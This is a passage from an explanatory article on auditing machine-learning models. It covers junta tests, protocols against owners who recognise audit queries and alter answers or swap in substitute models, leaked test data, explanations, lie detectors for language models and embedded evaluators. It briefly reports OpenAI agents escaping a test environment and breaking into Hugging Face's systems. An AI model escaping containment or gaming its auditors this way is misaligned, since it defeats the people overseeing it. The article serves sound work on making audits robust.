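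The auditor can instead run the distribution-free junta test on a mixture of half flagged and half unflagged real applications. If every 20-feature rule is wrong on more than 1% of this mixture, the model will probably fail. A pass is therefore evidence that some 20-feature rule is wrong on at most 2% of the flagged applications and at most 2% of the unflagged ones. When flags are rare, an error rate of 2% on unflagged applications still allows many false flags. If the lender flags 1 application in 65,536, a rule that wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces about 1,300 false flags for every real one.

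Relative distance also doesn't help if the rare behaviour has a common output. The loan model that denies certain women denies half of all inputs, so dividing by the number of denials only doubles the distance, to 1 input in 262,144. A random denied applicant is almost never one of these women. To find them, the auditor needs records that single out suspicious denials, such as complaints, appeals or cases where a human reviewer overruled the model.

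## What changes when the owner adapts its answers or offers more than answers?

Every guarantee so far assumes that one fixed function answers all the auditor's queries and treats them as it would treat real applications. A lender can break this assumption by recognising the audit and answering differently to hide something, or by updating its model in good faith.

### Where the proofs fail

The adaptive junta test works because redrawing the unlisted features of an ε-far model often changes its output, but the test applies only to the program that answers the queries. If the lender sends the auditor's queries to a separate five-feature program, the test correctly certifies that program, even though a different one handles customers' applications.

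The lender can easily recognise the auditor's queries. An application filled in by coin tosses may contain far more yeses than a real one, and even if the auditor starts from real applications, each is followed by a copy with the same values for the listed features. The lender can then pass without a second program by altering a few answers. Suppose five features are on the list and redrawing the others changes the decision 1% of the time. Only about five of the 479 pairs in the last stage then show a change, so the lender needs to alter only about five of 958 answers.

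*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta did something similar with its searchable library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

An update during the audit can also invalidate a rejection. Suppose the lender approves anyone with at least three yeses among five features, then raises the threshold to four between the two queries of a pair. An applicant with exactly three yeses is approved, but the redrawn copy, which has the same five values, is denied. The binary search then ends at one of the 995 features that neither version of the rule uses. To guard against this, the auditor can resubmit the twelve queries in the six final pairs in quick succession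 before reporting a rejection.

After an update, an earlier acceptance is still useful if the auditor knows how much the model changed. If the old model was within 1% of a 5-junta and the update changed at most 0.5% of decisions, the new model is within 1.5%. But the auditor needs new queries to measure the change, because the lender could preserve all 5,808 recorded answers and change every other one.

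### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues make it harder for an owner to alter a few well-chosen answers. Their example is an audit of the difference between two groups' loan approval rates. If the auditor submits 200 applications from each group, the lender can lower the measured difference by one percentage point by altering two answers.

In their protocol, the lender first answers a larger file of perhaps 2,000 applications and commits to the answers with a cryptographic digest. The auditor then picks 400 at random and retrieves only those answers. For each one, the auditor sends an encrypted list that marks the wanted entry. The lender cannot read this list but can combine it with its table of answers, and the auditor decrypts the result. Retrieving one entry from a one-gigabyte table takes about 0.12 seconds.

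Because the lender doesn't know which answers will count, it has to make corrections across the whole file, and by more than one point to allow for an unlucky sample. For a 95% chance of passing, Godinot and colleagues' formula gives 220 altered answers. Their theorem shows that 220 are enough, but not that all of them are necessary. If half of all applicants are approved, a normal approximation gives about 84, or 4% of the file, compared with 0.5% when the lender knows which 400 applications will count.

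The auditor can detect alterations by including applications whose real decisions it already knows. In experiments with credit, criminal-justice and hate-speech data, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection. With the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the file, the chance remained very small even with 50 known answers.

Hiding the selection doesn't stop a lender from answering the whole file with a five-feature program, but comparing its answers with known decisions can expose the substitution. If the program and the real model disagree on at least 1% of real applications, checking 299 random known decisions will reveal a disagreement with 95% probability. This works only if the lender doesn't recognise past applicants and copy the decisions from its records.

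### Audits that allow for updates

Yan and Zhang proposed that an audit should remain valid for any updated model that gives the same answers to the audit queries. To guarantee this, they assume the auditor knows which class of models the owner uses. Ajarra and Basu object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) that this guarantee requires enough queries to almost reconstruct the model, so an owner who must preserve the answers can hardly change the model.

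In Ajarra and Basu's framework, the owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to. A weak audit finds one of these models with nearly the same difference in approval rates as the current model. A strong audit finds all such models, so the owner knows which updates would preserve that difference. Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite class of models. For infinite classes, they introduce the SP dimension, which describes how many samples a weak audit needs.

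Five-feature rules on 1,000 features form a finite class, but an auditor would still have to trust the lender to choose its next model from the announced class. Checking that the lender did so requires another junta test.

*Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) presents AFA, a method that estimates properties of a model without knowing its class or reconstructing it. AFA avoids reconstruction because small errors in a copy can become large errors in the audited value. If one group makes up 5% of applicants, a copy that is wrong about 1% of applicants can misstate the difference in approval rates between that group and everyone else by up to 20 percentage points. AFA uses queries to search for the parity terms with the largest weights, then calculates the properties from those weights. Estimating a difference in approval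 rates to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Ajarra and colleagues prove that AFA's estimate of this difference is manipulation-proof when half of the model's parity weights (2ⁿ⁻¹ of them) change. If the features are set by coin tosses, a parity term that doesn't include sex has the same average for women and men, so it can't contribute to the difference between them. Half of all terms leave out sex, so the lender can change all their weights without changing the audited difference.

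This kind of resistance doesn't help the auditor detect answers from a different model or protect a certificate of sparsity. Suppose the lender replaces a rule that uses only feature 1 with the parity of 20 features, none of them sex. The difference in approval rates between the sexes is zero under both rules, but the new model is 50% away from every five-feature rule.

### Test data the model has already seen

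The earlier test on 5,465 past applications assumed that the model hadn't memorised them in training. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what an evaluator can learn without this assumption. The evaluator sees the model's outputs on a set of random inputs and has the correct answers, but the model's developer may have had the same inputs and answers.

The evaluator can then estimate the model's accuracy only if a small number of inputs account for most of the distribution. Talwar proves this by comparing two models that give the same outputs on the test set, one of which is right on all other inputs and the other wrong. The evaluator must give both the same estimate. If 5,465 samples are enough to estimate an error rate to within five percentage points on average, some set of 5,465 inputs must make up at least 90% of the distribution.

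This can't be true of loan applications with 1,000 answers set by coin tosses, but it may be true of questions to a transit company's chatbot, many of which are about the price of a monthly pass. Talwar also cites a collection of Reddit posts in which 1,000 words account for nearly three quarters of all word occurrences, and 10,000 for nearly 93%.

Even with few possible inputs, evaluation on leaked data takes many more samples than evaluation on fresh data. If there are 1,000 possible inputs and the answers are yes or no, Talwar's bound gives about 15 million samples for an estimate within three percentage points at 90% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,664 fresh samples would be enough. Leaked data requires more because a developer who has seen the test set can place the model's errors on inputs that are more common in reality than in the sample. Talwar proves that the need for extra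 samples is unavoidable in the worst case.

Extra queries can help if the correct answers follow a simple rule. A model that is close to some five-feature rule and agrees with the test set could still follow one rule on the test set and a different one everywhere else. The evaluator therefore has to find out what the model's general rule would decide about each test input. A procedure that works this out from the model's outputs on other inputs is called a self-corrector.

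If a model is close to a 5-junta, the auditor can use a junta test to identify the five features. The auditor then keeps an applicant's values for those features, redraws the other 995 several times, and queries the model on each new application. The majority decision shows how the model's general rule treats that applicant. A memorised answer can't affect it because the redrawn applications are almost certainly not in the test set. The auditor then compares these majority decisions with the correct answers.

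Talwar's result for k-juntas uses on the order of (2ᵏ + k log n)/α² labelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where α is the desired accuracy. The loan model would need about 8,200 examples for an accuracy of ten percentage points and 820,000 for one point. The estimate can also be too high by an amount proportional to the true error and the model's distance from the nearest k-junta. The guarantee requires that no input be more than twice as likely as it would be if coin tosses set every feature, which rules out most real populations.

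### What explanations add

An owner can also help the auditor by explaining the model's decisions, for example by giving a counterfactual, which is the closest input that gets the opposite decision. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, calculate how many queries explanations save when the auditor wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature.

If the model applies a cutoff to a weighted sum of numerical features, one counterfactual is enough. Suppose the lender approves an applicant if 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 50, with both in thousands of dollars, and ignores age. An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 5 scores 35. The closest approved applicant has an income of 6.8, savings of 7.4 and the same age. The changes of 1.8 and 2.4 are in the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 4, and age doesn't change because its weight is zero.

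This explanation also resolves the junta question for such a model, because the features that change are as many as the relevant features. Without explanations, learning the weights of a model with d features takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, or about 6,600 for 1,000 features and a 1% tolerance.

For a decision tree, the owner can explain each decision by listing the questions the tree asked. The auditor changes an answer along this path to explore another branch, and continues until the feature appears. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, but Yadav and colleagues needed far fewer on average for trees up to 15 questions deep:

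| Data | Feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Covertype (forest land) | wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All three trees used the feature in question. If a tree doesn't use it, the auditor has to explore every branch to be certain of that. A path that includes the feature doesn't prove that the feature affects the decision, because both answers may lead to the same decision. A distinguishing pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different decisions, would prove it.

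Anchors, the almost-certain reasons mentioned earlier, can help less. In the worst case, they save no queries when the model is a weighted sum. With typical anchors, though, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries on the Adult data.

The auditor also has to trust the explanations. A lender that does use age could return a counterfactual that changes only income and savings. The auditor can easily confirm that the counterfactual gets the opposite decision, but not that it is the closest such input. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling random points that are closer to the applicant. With 1,000 features, fewer than 1 in 10³⁴ of those points may get the opposite decision, even if the true counterfactual is less than half as far away as the false one. Changing only the applicant's age would expose the false counterfactual much sooner. Yadav and colleagues likewise conclude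 that an auditor who suspects false anchors should ignore them and test random pairs, since verifying an anchor takes more queries.

### Letting the owner do most of the work

An owner can also run most of the evaluations if the auditor can check them. Measuring an influence to within one percentage point takes 18,445 pairs of inputs. The auditor can choose the pairs at random, ask the lender to report which ones show a change, and then repeat 299 of them on the model. If the lender has misreported at least 1% of the pairs, the repeats will reveal an error with 95% probability. If they reveal none, the reported influence is within two percentage points of the true one with about 90% confidence. This takes the auditor 598 queries instead of 36,890.

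This is the simplest form of the protocol in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, which also gives a version with shorter messages. For a precision of g, the auditor makes on the order of 1/g evaluations and the owner makes on the order of 1/g². The paper proves that the auditor can't succeed with substantially fewer, and that the two together always need at least on the order of 1/g².

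If the inputs must come from a real population, the auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² of them, however much the owner helps. If a public program generates the inputs, the owner can evaluate them once for many auditors, each of whom checks a few of the results. A lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model can determine the inputs, so that nobody can choose favourable ones.

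The protocol can also work when the owner's and auditor's judges disagree about some outputs. If they disagree about 2% of outputs, the auditor can still tell good values from bad ones, provided the two are more than four percentage points apart.

An owner who claims that at most five features matter can help more simply by naming them. The auditor then needs only 300 pairs, or 600 queries, instead of up to 5,808. But all these reductions depend on the auditor's own queries reaching the real model. A lender that runs a substitute model for the audit can truthfully report the substitute's results and pass every check.

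### Reading the weights

An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the network privately, so the owner can't alter the answers. The auditor can also read the weights directly. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, ask how many weights a tester has to read in networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative.

Their main result concerns whether a network with one hidden layer outputs zero for every input. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard. But a tester that reads a random part of the network can distinguish networks that always output zero from those that can't be made to do so by changing a share ε of their weights. The number of weights it reads depends on ε and the allowed error, not on the size of the network. For some networks that the tester correctly rejects, an auditor querying random inputs would need exponentially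 many queries to see a non-zero output.

With ε = 10% and a 5% chance of error, the bound is still about 28 million weights, ignoring constants. A network with 1,000 features and 1,000 hidden units has only about a million weights, so the auditor should read them all.

Distance here also depends on how many weights differ, so two networks can be close and still disagree on about half of all decisions. Suppose each of the 1,000 hidden units passes on feature 1 and the network approves if their sum is positive, so it approves half of all applicants. We can change ten of the units so that each adds up all the features and counts against approval. This changes at most 1% of the weights in each layer, but the network now denies almost everyone.

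Czumaj and Sohler list junta testing in this model as an open question. They also show that access to weights doesn't remove the difficulty of testing under an unknown input distribution. If distance is measured under a distribution that the tester can only sample, even testing whether the output is constant takes a number of queries almost proportional to the number of features.

### What outside evaluators can see

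Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much better an auditor can detect false answers with access to a model's internals. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated an owner who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They used a neural network to distinguish honest responses from false ones and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

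With yes/no outputs alone, the score stayed at about 0.5 no matter how many queries the auditor made. Adding the model's numerical output and the values in its three hidden layers raised the score to about 0.69 on average. The hidden-layer values were the model's real ones for the other input, so the experiment didn't test an owner who invents them.

For estimating a difference in approval rates, extra queries helped much more than access to the model's internals, because the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. A junta test also concerns only outputs, so deeper access would be most useful for checking that the outputs are genuine.

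More access can also mislead an auditor. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99. On kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, they averaged 0.67, and for some of these kinds, access to the models' internals made the results worse.

By late 2026, some outside evaluators were working inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though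 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with more than query access could help check assumptions that they can't check with queries alone. If they can see the systems that serve customers, they can compare the audited model with the one in use, look for code that treats test inputs differently, and find out when the model changed. They could also learn from usage logs which inputs are common in practice, and from training records whether test data leaked.

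How much of this outside investigators can do depends on the terms of their access. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.
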